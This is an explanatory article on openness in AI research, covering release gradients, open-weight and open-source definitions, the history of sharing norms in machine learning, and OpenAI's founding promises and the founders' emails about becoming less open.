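# Openness in AI research: from OpenAI's founding promise to staged release and closed models

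## What does openness mean in AI research?

Openness in AI research is the degree to which the people who build an AI system let outsiders read about it, use it, inspect it, change it and rebuild it. By custom, AI researchers long shared their papers, and often their code, data and trained models. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, promised to do the same when it was founded in 2015. In 2019 it held back its language model GPT-2, citing possible misuse, and released it in stages. Within a few years the leading companies had stopped describing how they build their strongest models. They cite both safety and competition as reasons, and outsiders disagree about how much weight each deserves.

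People in that dispute use the word "open" to mean quite different things, and one company can release both open and closed models in the same month. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it runs only on servers it controls, and GPT-OSS, a pair of models that anyone can download.

### What a trained language model is

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The calculation runs through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights.

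Training sets those numbers. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, in a stage called pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model with selected examples and feedback, a stage called post-training.

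Training a language model produces a file of numbers. Anyone with that file, the code to run it and adequate hardware can use the model. The file does not list the texts used in training.

Most people use AI models only as part of a system, which combines one or more models with a chat window, filters, web search and instructions that the user does not see. In this sense, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

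### What a laboratory can share or withhold

| What the laboratory shares | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| The idea, in a talk or a short announcement | Judge whether it is plausible and try it independently |
| The paper | Check the reasoning; attempt a rebuild, if the paper gives enough detail |
| The training code | See exactly what the developers did; run the same method on other data |
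| The training data | Look for errors, bias or leaked test questions; rebuild the model, given the code and enough computing power |
| The weights | Run a fixed version privately, study its internals and modify it by further training |
| Patent rights | Use a published method without risking a lawsuit |
| Use through an API | Send inputs and read outputs |

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive answers, without the customer getting a copy of the model. Patents differ from the other items in the list because patent offices publish the inventions they protect. A method can therefore be fully public while its owner keeps the right to stop others from using it.

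*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a model release into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes. The lowest class requires the architecture (the layout of the network), the final weights and basic documentation. These let outsiders study, modify and share the model, but not confirm everything its maker claims. The middle class adds the code for training and testing so that outsiders can check those claims. The top class adds the training data, the code that prepared it and snapshots of the weights from earlier in training, and is the only class that makes a full rebuild realistic.

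Weights differ in practice from everything else on the list because a company cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, whereas it can cut off an API customer at any time. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk, since a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release.

Some people who can download a model also lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta offers for download, needs at least eight high-end graphics processors even in compressed form. These cost $200,000 or more upfront, not including servers. Many university groups could download the model but would have to rent hardware to run it.

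### Merton's norm of "communism"

The expectation that researchers share their work is much older than AI. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account of it in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), where he named four norms that scientists hold binding on one another. He called one of them "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Merton argued that discoveries belong to the community because they grow out of past and present collaboration, and that the discoverer can claim little beyond recognition and esteem.

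Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Later writers admired his talent but disapproved of his secrecy, and Aldous Huxley considered such a man selfish and anti-social. Merton took this disapproval as evidence that the norm exists. Scientists also have a personal interest in following it, because they have to publish to get credit.

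Merton saw that the norm would conflict with industry's treatment of technology as private property. He cited an 1897 case about the Bell telephone company, in which an American court held that an inventor may keep an invention from the public altogether. Some scientists responded by patenting their own work to make sure that the public could use it. An AI company that publishes research and sells a product is subject to the expectations of both science and industry.

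A norm is looser than a rule or a contract. Whoever makes a rule can change it. A conference, for example, may require every submission to include code and drop the requirement the next year. A contract binds the parties who signed it, and a court can enforce it. Nobody enacts a norm or can repeal one by decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm on condition that they believe that others follow it and that others think people ought to follow it. The norm therefore fades if people stop holding either belief.

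The second belief separates a norm from a common practice. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did. With a norm, people hold each other to account. A laboratory that keeps its weights secret has usually broken no law or agreement, so its critics can only blame it or refuse to work for it or cite it.

Researchers can also endorse sharing without doing it. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) reviewed 3,967 papers, mostly medical, that developed or tested statistical and machine-learning models for prediction. Only 12.2% shared their code. Among papers published in 2025, 29.7% of those that cited TRIPOD+AI, a recent reporting guideline, shared code, compared with 11.8% of those that cited only the older version. Researchers who cite the newer guideline may already be keener on sharing, so the gap is weak evidence that written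 guidance changes behaviour.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those invited, 524 replied, or about 17%. While 84% said that a high-level description of the methods must be shared every time, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Respondents generally thought that researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, data and models. Answers from academic and industry researchers did not differ significantly. OpenAI had first withheld GPT-2 some months before the survey, which may have influenced the replies. Still, the results suggest that only a minority of the field would have objected to a laboratory that explained its methods but withheld its model weights.

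### Open source and open weights

In ordinary software, "open source" has a settled meaning. An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the source code. A trained model has no exact equivalent of source code. Users run and adjust its weights, but developers produce those weights using data and training code.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in 2024. It keeps the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system. To make those freedoms practical, it requires developers to release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release training data that they cannot share.

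Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) objects to that last concession. It argues that training data is the source code of a neural network, because the data is how the model gets programmed, so a definition that lets developers leave some of it out makes no sense. The Initiative responds that a stricter test would rule out open source AI in fields where the law forbids sharing the data. Both positions have some merit, because medical records are a real obstacle, and an outsider who has only a description of the data cannot repeat the training run.

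"Open weights" is a much weaker standard. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it. The training data and training code can stay secret. Most well-known models that companies have advertised as open source, including Meta's Llama family, are open-weight at best, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that calling them open source overstates how much their makers disclose. Companies also have a financial reason to stretch the term, because the European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from reporting duties.

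Llama's licence is not open source because it forbids certain uses. Such bans are hard to enforce once a model's files have been released. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese developers used Llama for military purposes despite an explicit ban. White and colleagues report that nearly two thirds of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, had no licence at all, which leaves users unsure what they may legally do.

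### Solaiman's gradient of release

Since so much lies between secrecy and full disclosure, several researchers have proposed scales. The best known comes from Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them in six steps:

- **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the system, though the public may know of it. DeepMind's language model Gopher is an example.
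- **Staged release.** The developer publishes the system bit by bit and studies the risks in between, as OpenAI did with the four sizes of GPT-2 in 2019.
- **Hosted access.** People use the model through a web page or an app, and can do little beyond typing a request and reading the answer. ChatGPT began this way.
- **API access.** Customers connect their own software to the model, and the developer can watch for misuse and limit or end their access. GPT-3, in 2020, is the standard case.
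- **Downloadable.** Outsiders get the weights, but the developer holds back other components. Solaiman's example is Meta's OPT-175B.
- **Fully open.** Every component is public, including the training data. The volunteer collective EleutherAI released its model GPT-J on these terms.

More open releases make outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman also reports that developers withhold training data over concerns about intellectual property, privacy and consent, and training code and settings over concerns about competition, intellectual property and misuse. The same decision can therefore have both commercial and safety motives, and an outsider cannot tell from the decision alone which of them prevailed.

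The scale is imperfect. Staged release is a schedule rather than a level of access like the other steps, and GPT-2, which was released in stages, is now simply downloadable. Developers can also lose control of their position on the scale. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

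Researchers disagree even about what counts as fully open. Solaiman puts BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in public, in that category. White and colleagues do not, because its licence restricts what people may do with it. They prefer to judge how complete a release is separately from how freely its licence lets others use what is in it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives a current example from the open end of the scale, the Allen Institute for AI, which has released powerful models together with their data and code.

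### A worked example

A company can publish a paper about a new language model and sell access through an API while keeping the weights and training data private, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

Any researcher can read the paper and build on its idea, which satisfies a large part of Merton's norm. Customers can use the model if they pay and the company accepts them, for as long as the company chooses. They can modify it only in ways the company sells, such as a service that trains the model further on a customer's examples while the altered weights stay on the company's servers. Whether others can rebuild the model depends on how much detail the paper gives, and then on whether they can find comparable data and a very large budget. The paper does not settle any patent questions. The model is neither open-weight nor open source. It is at the API step of Solaiman's gradient and does not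 qualify for even the lowest class in White and colleagues' framework.

Checking is the hardest to judge. An outsider can rerun the paper's tests through the API, but Michaelov and colleagues identify three obstacles:

- The company may change the model without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions.
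- The outsider cannot tell whether an answer comes from the model itself or from filters and hidden instructions around it.
- The outsider may see only the text that comes out, without the probabilities behind it, and never sees the network's internal workings.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is enough to prove that a language model can do something, but not to study the internal mechanism. In principle, researchers could also use a closed model for measurements and comparisons, but only if the company fixes the version and guarantees lasting access to it. GPT-3 was easier to study than most closed models in one respect, because OpenAI originally served it without a surrounding system. But OpenAI has since retired the original GPT-3 models, so nobody can repeat the experiments that researchers ran on them.

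Now suppose the company releases its next model through the same API, but with a paper that omits the architecture, the data and the training method. The model's place on Solaiman's gradient stays the same, and customers may notice no difference, but other researchers lose the means to learn from the work. Only separate measures of disclosure, such as the transparency scores that some groups now give developers, reflect this loss.

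## How did sharing become the custom among AI researchers?

Merton wrote about science in general. In AI, the custom of sharing papers, data and code quickly and for free took about thirty years to form, from the late 1980s to 2018. Funders, journal editors and conference organisers did much to establish it, and companies joined in when they began hiring academics. Their rules and campaigns dealt with all three, but rarely with trained models.

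### Shared benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. Every team works on the same task with the same data, and the organisers score all entries in the same way. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the method to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. From the 1980s they promoted it in speech recognition and machine translation as the Common Task Framework. IBM supplied data and DARPA sponsored the work.

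Benchmark scores helped DARPA decide what to fund. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the agency had enough authority and money to make benchmarking a new norm in AI research. So researchers in these fields began working from shared data partly because a funder wanted comparable results.

The internet made the data easier to pass around. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that a graduate student, David Aha, set up the UCI machine learning repository, from which anyone could download datasets. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. After a neural network won in 2012, much of the field turned to that technique.

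The statistician Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the speed of recent AI progress to the combination of shared data, shared code and public contests. A researcher who has all three can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and post a better score. If one is missing, the process stalls. In the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest that ended in 2009, the teams had the same data and a leaderboard, but most did not share code, so others could not build directly on their methods.

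Donoho thinks that other techniques would have brought similar progress if neural networks had not taken off, though nobody can test that. He also notes that computing power and company investment grew enormously in the same years, so sharing was probably one cause among several.

### The 2001 resignations from *Machine Learning*

Researchers also needed to read one another's papers, and in the 1990s the field's main journal, *Machine Learning*, charged for access. In 2000 the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling founded a free online alternative, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), and invited the older journal's editors to join. In October 2001 forty members of the *Machine Learning* editorial board resigned in a public letter. Jordan (2001) circulated the letter to colleagues in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. The signatories included Geoffrey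 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later became two of the best-known figures in deep learning.

The signatories wrote that commercial publishers had served authors well fifteen years earlier, when papers did not circulate easily and needed to be printed and distributed. The internet had removed that difficulty, but the journal still charged institutions $1,050 a year for unrestricted access and individuals $120. Authors received none of this money. The signatories argued that authors should at least get the widest possible readership in return, and that the fees prevented this. JMLR put every article online for free and let authors keep the copyright, while MIT Press sold a printed edition.

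*Constructive response and policy from Kluwer* (Harnad, 2001) includes forwarded messages in which the journal's executive editor, Robert Holte, disputed parts of this account. He pointed out that a third of the board had stayed. The publisher, Kluwer, already made papers free on its website between acceptance and printing, a period of about six months, and authors could post their own papers on their personal pages at any time. Harnad, a campaigner for free access, concluded that nobody needed to resign or found rival journals, because authors could make the whole literature free by posting their papers themselves.

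Harnad was right that permission to post removed the legal obstacle, but his solution depended on every author posting their own papers, whereas JMLR made free access automatic. Machine-learning researchers ended up adopting both approaches. JMLR became one of the field's most prestigious journals, and authors also began posting their own papers in very large numbers.

### Preprints and open review

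Most of those authors used arXiv, a website started by the physicist Paul Ginsparg in 1991, where researchers post papers for anyone to read. A paper posted before reviewers have accepted it is called a preprint. ArXiv, the Association for Computing Machinery and other groups opened a computing section in 1998, but for a decade most computer scientists preferred to post papers on their own web pages.

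Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv for copies of 82,427 papers published since 2007 at 63 selective computer science conferences, counting a match when the title and at least one author name were the same. They found copies of 1% of the papers from 2007 and 23% of those from 2017. In machine learning and theoretical computer science the figure was above 60%, while researchers in some other areas hardly used the site. These figures underestimate free access because the method missed retitled papers and copies on personal pages.

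Speed was a large part of the appeal of preprints. The top computer science conferences reject most submissions, and rejected authors may wait months for the next deadline. A preprint lets others read the work in the meantime. Sutton and Gong found that authors had posted 56% of the 2017 arXiv copies before or during review. In some well-known cases, other researchers had already built on a paper by the time its authors presented it, and they gave their own talks in the same session.

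This speed made fair reviewing somewhat harder. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but a reviewer who has seen the preprint may know who wrote the paper. In 2017, one large conference on language processing rejected submissions whose authors had not disclosed a preprint.

In 2013 Andrew McCallum, another signatory of the 2001 letter, created OpenReview, a website where conferences can publish submissions and reviews. A new conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), used it from the start. ICLR received 67 submissions in 2013 and 647 in 2017, and *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research* (2025) puts the 2025 figure at over 11,600.

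Conferences differ in how much of their peer review they make public, according to *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025). ICLR publishes every submission, accepted or rejected, with its anonymous reviews. NeurIPS, the field's leading conference (called NIPS until 2018), publishes reviews of accepted papers and lets rejected authors choose whether to make theirs public. ICML, the other large conference, kept all reviews private until 2025.

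Rao and colleagues also surveyed 2,385 participants in the review process. More than 80% supported publishing the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1% wanted conferences to publish all rejected manuscripts. Many worried that the next reviewers would hold an earlier rejection against a paper.

### Free software and requests for code

In 2007 JMLR began to review and publish open-source software as well as articles. *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), a post on the blog Earning My Turns by a researcher who helped prepare the proposal, justifies the change by arguing that money and effort follow academic recognition, so programmers needed something colleagues could cite. Merton had described the same incentive for papers.

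Free frameworks made code much easier to reuse. A framework is a library of ready-made parts for building and training models, so researchers who use the same one can run each other's programs with little rewriting. According to *70 years of machine learning in geoscience in review* (2020), early machine-learning software was mainly commercial packages and isolated university projects. Torch appeared in 2002, and Theano, from the University of Montreal, in 2007.

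Companies then took over much of this work. *Should I use TensorFlow* (2016) describes how Google separated its TensorFlow framework from its internal systems and released it under an open-source licence in November 2015. Microsoft also released a framework, and Facebook backed PyTorch, a successor to Torch. The Montreal group stopped developing Theano in 2017, once companies offered strong free alternatives. Researchers gained better tools but came to depend on companies for them. A company could also release a framework without releasing any of the models it had built with it.

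Good tools did not guarantee that authors would share their own code. In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo checked whether 400 papers from two long-established AI conferences documented the details needed to repeat the work. None documented all of them, and on average the papers covered only 20% to 30%. MIT Technology Review's *Researchers are struggling to replicate AI studies* (2018) reports that 6% of 400 conference papers, probably the same sample, came with code and a third came with data.

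Conference organisers responded by asking for code in increasingly firm terms. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, compare three conferences:

| Conference | What it told authors about code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | They may include it | Not given | Under 50% |
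| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged; reviewers would take it into account | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected, but not required, with accepted papers that present experiments on a new algorithm | 40% | 74.4% |

The wording may have helped, but code sharing was already spreading, and comparing successive years cannot separate its effect from the existing trend. The figures may also overstate how much code was shared. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers confirmed the code for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it.

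Shared code seems to help others repeat results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen et al. (2025) fully or partly reproduced 86% of the studies that had shared code and data, against 33% of those that had shared only data. Careful researchers may be more willing to show their code, which would explain some of the gap.

### The 2018 boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*

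By 2018 nearly all the main machine-learning journals and conferences let people read papers for free and charged authors nothing to publish them. When the publisher Springer Nature announced a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University organised a boycott. Those who joined promised not to submit papers to the new journal, review for it or edit it. Dietterich had edited *Machine Learning* in the 1990s and signed the 2001 letter.

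The petition went online on a Saturday in late April. It had 2,160 signatures by the following Tuesday, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018), and about 3,000 by 15 May, according to a count from the journal *Science* cited in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018).

The signatories objected to subscriptions because many universities cannot afford them. They also rejected the usual alternative, charging authors instead of readers, because it shuts out researchers with small budgets. They wanted journals to be free for both. Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) also describes unease about publishers using prestigious brands to enter new disciplines.

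Springer Nature replied that a selective journal with professional editors costs money, and that spreading the cost over many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. Ginsparg called the boycott principled but doubted that journals could run at no cost. He told *Science* that servers are cheap, but somebody has to pay for systematic quality control. Machine learning had partly avoided this expense because volunteers do the reviewing and conferences cover other costs. The new journal launched in January 2019 as planned.

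*Promise of boycott*, in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, reports that people at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM signed the petition alongside academics. The company signers included Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook. Signing required little of their employers, because the petition concerned who pays for published papers, and a company could support it fully while keeping its code, data and models private. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article complained that scientists who moved from universities to companies took some of their work out of public reach altogether, and that this seemed to bother people less than journal fees.

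### Why companies published

Companies in most industries keep their research secret because publishing it helps competitors. For about a decade, AI was an exception. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, attributes this mainly to recruitment. Technology companies wanted to hire leading academics, such as Hinton, who went to Google, and LeCun, who went to Facebook. The companies offered them much higher pay and promised that they could keep publishing.

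That promise mattered because a researcher who publishes nothing for five years has little to show a university or another employer. Students also learned from the papers which companies had interesting problems and good colleagues. Companies benefited from releasing their frameworks as free software too, because outsiders could improve them and new employees might already know how to use them.

Albergotti gives a journalist's summary without hiring figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Apple's history fits his explanation. Apple was competing for the same people as Google and Facebook, but it published almost none of its AI research until December 2016, when its director of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, announced at the NIPS conference that staff could publish. Pesquisa FAPESP noted that Apple was missing from the companies whose staff backed the 2018 boycott. Apple did become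 more open, though, and Emily Fox, who held posts at Apple and the University of Washington, co-wrote the report on the NeurIPS code policy with Pineau.

Publishing also posed little commercial risk at the time. Google earned its money from advertising, which a rival with a better translation method did not threaten. Companies could therefore keep the promise to staff most easily while research results were not closely tied to the products they sold.

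### What rivals gained from the Transformer paper

In June 2017, Google researchers posted *Attention Is All You Need* on arXiv, six months before they presented it at NIPS. The paper introduced the Transformer, a new neural network architecture for processing text. Earlier networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage at once to determine which ones affect the meaning of each. Chips that do many calculations in parallel can therefore train it much faster.

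"Attention Is All You Need" used nearly every part of the sharing system. It reported the transformer's results on public translation benchmarks, listed the settings used, and came with code built on TensorFlow. A competitor could check the results and start adapting the design within days.

OpenAI used the transformer architecture from Google's paper in its first GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") model, which it presented in June 2018. Albergotti credits the paper's wide circulation with speeding up the development of large language models, including GPT. OpenAI still had to collect text, pay for computing and work out how to turn a design for translation into a general language model. But it did not have to discover the architecture, and Google had already paid for the failed attempts that usually come before such a discovery.

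Google also benefited from the Transformer design, using it in BERT, the language model it published in October 2018. But publishing research can help a company's competitors. Josh Albrecht of the AI start-up Imbue told Albergotti that most of the successful AI companies build on work from Google or from universities. Start-ups have an interest in others being open, but the Transformer supports his point. Google later obtained a patent on the design, and it has disclosed little about how its Gemini models work.

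### How open was the field before 2019?

The survey figures on code are evidence that researchers did not share everything before AI's turn to secrecy, though some later accounts imply that they did. Much of the missing code belonged to companies. Futurism's *The specter of replication*, summarising an article in *Science*, lists reasons why authors did not share their code: it belonged to an employer, it relied on other unpublished code, it was unfinished, they feared competition, or they had lost it.

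Pineau and colleagues heard similar objections when they introduced the NeurIPS policy. Hospitals and banks could not release confidential records, and some company researchers had built their experiments on private software. Company authors often left code out of their first submission, though most reported providing it by the final version. The organisers accepted that some authors had good reasons not to share, and they did not aim for full compliance.

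Papers also left out know-how that their authors took for granted. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who expected their results to hold up may have been more willing to help, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many papers left out information readers needed to replicate them.

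Cost was becoming an obstacle too. Even with the code and data, few groups could afford to repeat the training of BERT or of AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat a world champion at the board game Go. Pineau and colleagues answer that others reproduced both systems within months or even weeks. But for Go they cite a rebuild of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, by researchers at Facebook, which had computing resources that almost no university could match. Publishing the most expensive work was already helping other large companies more than the academics whose customs had led companies to publish.

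*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes strong norms of openness in the field and cites the boycott as evidence. It also notes that few researchers or laboratories always published a system that others could run, or enough detail for others to replicate the work easily. Researchers had long decided case by case what to release, often for practical and commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn against using those habits to justify sharing less.

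## What did OpenAI promise in 2015, and what became of the promise?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX; Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI later defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They did not want Google, which owned DeepMind, to build it first.

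Like Google and Facebook, OpenAI could attract researchers by letting them publish, but it also wrote sharing into its founding documents. Those documents differ in how much they promise and in who could enforce them. The founders' private emails show that they expected to share less over time.

### The founding documents

| Document | What OpenAI wrote about sharing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
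| Certificate of incorporation, 8 December 2015 | It "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | States the charity's legal purpose, which attorneys general can enforce |
| Public announcement, 11 December 2015 | Researchers will be "strongly encouraged to publish"; OpenAI will "freely collaborate" with other institutions | Little or none |
| Bylaws, 4 January 2016 | Nothing | Bind the organisation's internal government |
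| Application for tax exemption, September 2016 | Research free to the public; software under open-source licences | Describes plans to the tax authority; OpenAI must report later changes |

The announcement is the best known of these texts, but it makes the weakest commitment. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces it in full. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish "papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents it obtained. They did not mention datasets or trained models, or use the term "open source". Encouraging researchers to publish also did not commit OpenAI to publishing anything itself.

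They also made safety a condition of sharing the technology, saying AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs three days earlier. Both versions referred to disseminating AI "as broadly as possible" and did not mention safety.

The certificate of incorporation carries more weight because it is the legal document that creates a corporation and, for a charity, fixes what its property is for. OpenAI included a copy in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's charity regulator. In the certificate, OpenAI dedicated its property "irrevocably" to its stated purposes, and the article that sets out those purposes includes open-sourcing technology.

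The clause is loosely worded, however. "Will seek to" requires only an effort, and "when applicable" leaves open when the clause applies and who decides. OpenAI could have kept much of its technology private and still argued that it had complied.

A court would have to work out what the clause means. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, explains that courts in Delaware and California interpret such documents much like contracts. Delaware courts follow the plain meaning and turn to outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous. California courts consider outside evidence if it supports a meaning the words can reasonably have. The founders' statements to each other could therefore matter in either state.

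OpenAI could also amend its own certificate. The bylaws gave its members a vote on any amendment and made the directors the only members. The directors could therefore vote to rewrite the charity's purpose, though the attorneys general could still object if the directors misused its assets.

OpenAI was most specific about openness in its application to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes the main passages. OpenAI wrote that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission", and that it would post results on its website and release its software under open-source licences. It said it had no plans to develop commercial products. It also intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property, which is compatible with these plans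 because people who release open-source software normally keep the copyright.

The IRS granted OpenAI's tax exemption in November 2016. An application for exemption describes what an organisation intends to do, and the law allows those intentions to change. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had to report any changes on its annual tax returns and had done so. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the mission had stayed the same while the way of pursuing it had evolved with the technology.

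In November 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The bylaws that the directors adopted six weeks later contain no such rule. OpenAI started work with no firm duty to publish and no procedure in its bylaws for deciding what to hold back.

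### The founders' emails

Altman's plan for the bylaws became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which revealed the founders' correspondence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it. Altman raised the limits of openness at the start, proposing in June 2015 that a foundation own the technology and that its governors have "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

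The emails also show how much the founders thought about recruitment. Brockman wrote in November that the announcement mainly had to appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. Musk told Altman in December that its whole point was to attract top talent. They had reason to worry, because Altman heard on launch day that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a large counteroffer.

OpenAI could not easily compete on pay. It first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year each and raised this by $100,000 the day after the launch. According to Brockman, one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. OpenAI had to make up some of the difference with a mission that researchers admired and the freedom to publish.

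On 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published the essay "Should AI Be Open?". Two weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk the link. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the danger to the world, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The first published copies of the email hid the sender's name, but a trial exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) shows that it was Hassabis.

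Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised the essay's argument, which rests on two assumptions:

- AI development ends in a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes very quickly from modest abilities to overwhelming ones.
- A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one.

If both are true and a laboratory publishes everything it learns, an unscrupulous group with enough hardware could skip the research and the safety work and build the unsafe version. Because the takeoff would be fast, nobody would have time to respond.

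Sutskever did not dispute this and expected OpenAI to become "less open" as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

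Hassabis ran the competitor that OpenAI had set out to beat, so he had an interest in slowing OpenAI down. That helps explain why the founders discussed the objection among themselves but did not revise their public statements. It does not affect the argument itself, which Sutskever accepted on its merits.

In March 2016 a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer and showed it to Musk, who replied, "Sounds good". Brockman wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that in every case OpenAI would give away "all the benefits" of its research.

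A one-word email is weak evidence of what its sender believed, but together these messages show all four men proposing or accepting limits on openness between June 2015 and March 2016. OpenAI's plan for openness was therefore conditional from the start.

### Shared science or shared benefits?

People who accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise and people who defend it usually understand the word "open" differently.

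One reading of the promise is that OpenAI would publish its findings and code so that others could learn from them, check them and build on them. This is close to the norm that Merton described, and outsiders can check whether OpenAI has kept such a promise by looking at what it publishes. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits at Tufts University, similarly describes OpenAI's original purpose in Claims Journal (2026) as making its findings public and royalty-free.

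On the other reading, openness meant that OpenAI would make sure everyone benefited from AI, whether or not they could see how it worked. The test of that promise is who can use the technology, at what price, and who receives the money.

OpenAI took the second view in March 2024, when it answered Musk's first lawsuit. In a statement signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other founders, OpenAI (2024) argued that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and that Musk had understood this. As evidence, the founders quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup", but in the body of the statement they cut the email off just before Sutskever's remark about recruitment. They also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people used the free version of ChatGPT.

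The emails support OpenAI on the narrow point. None of the founding documents contains a promise to open-source AGI, and Musk agreed in writing that OpenAI could eventually stop sharing its science.

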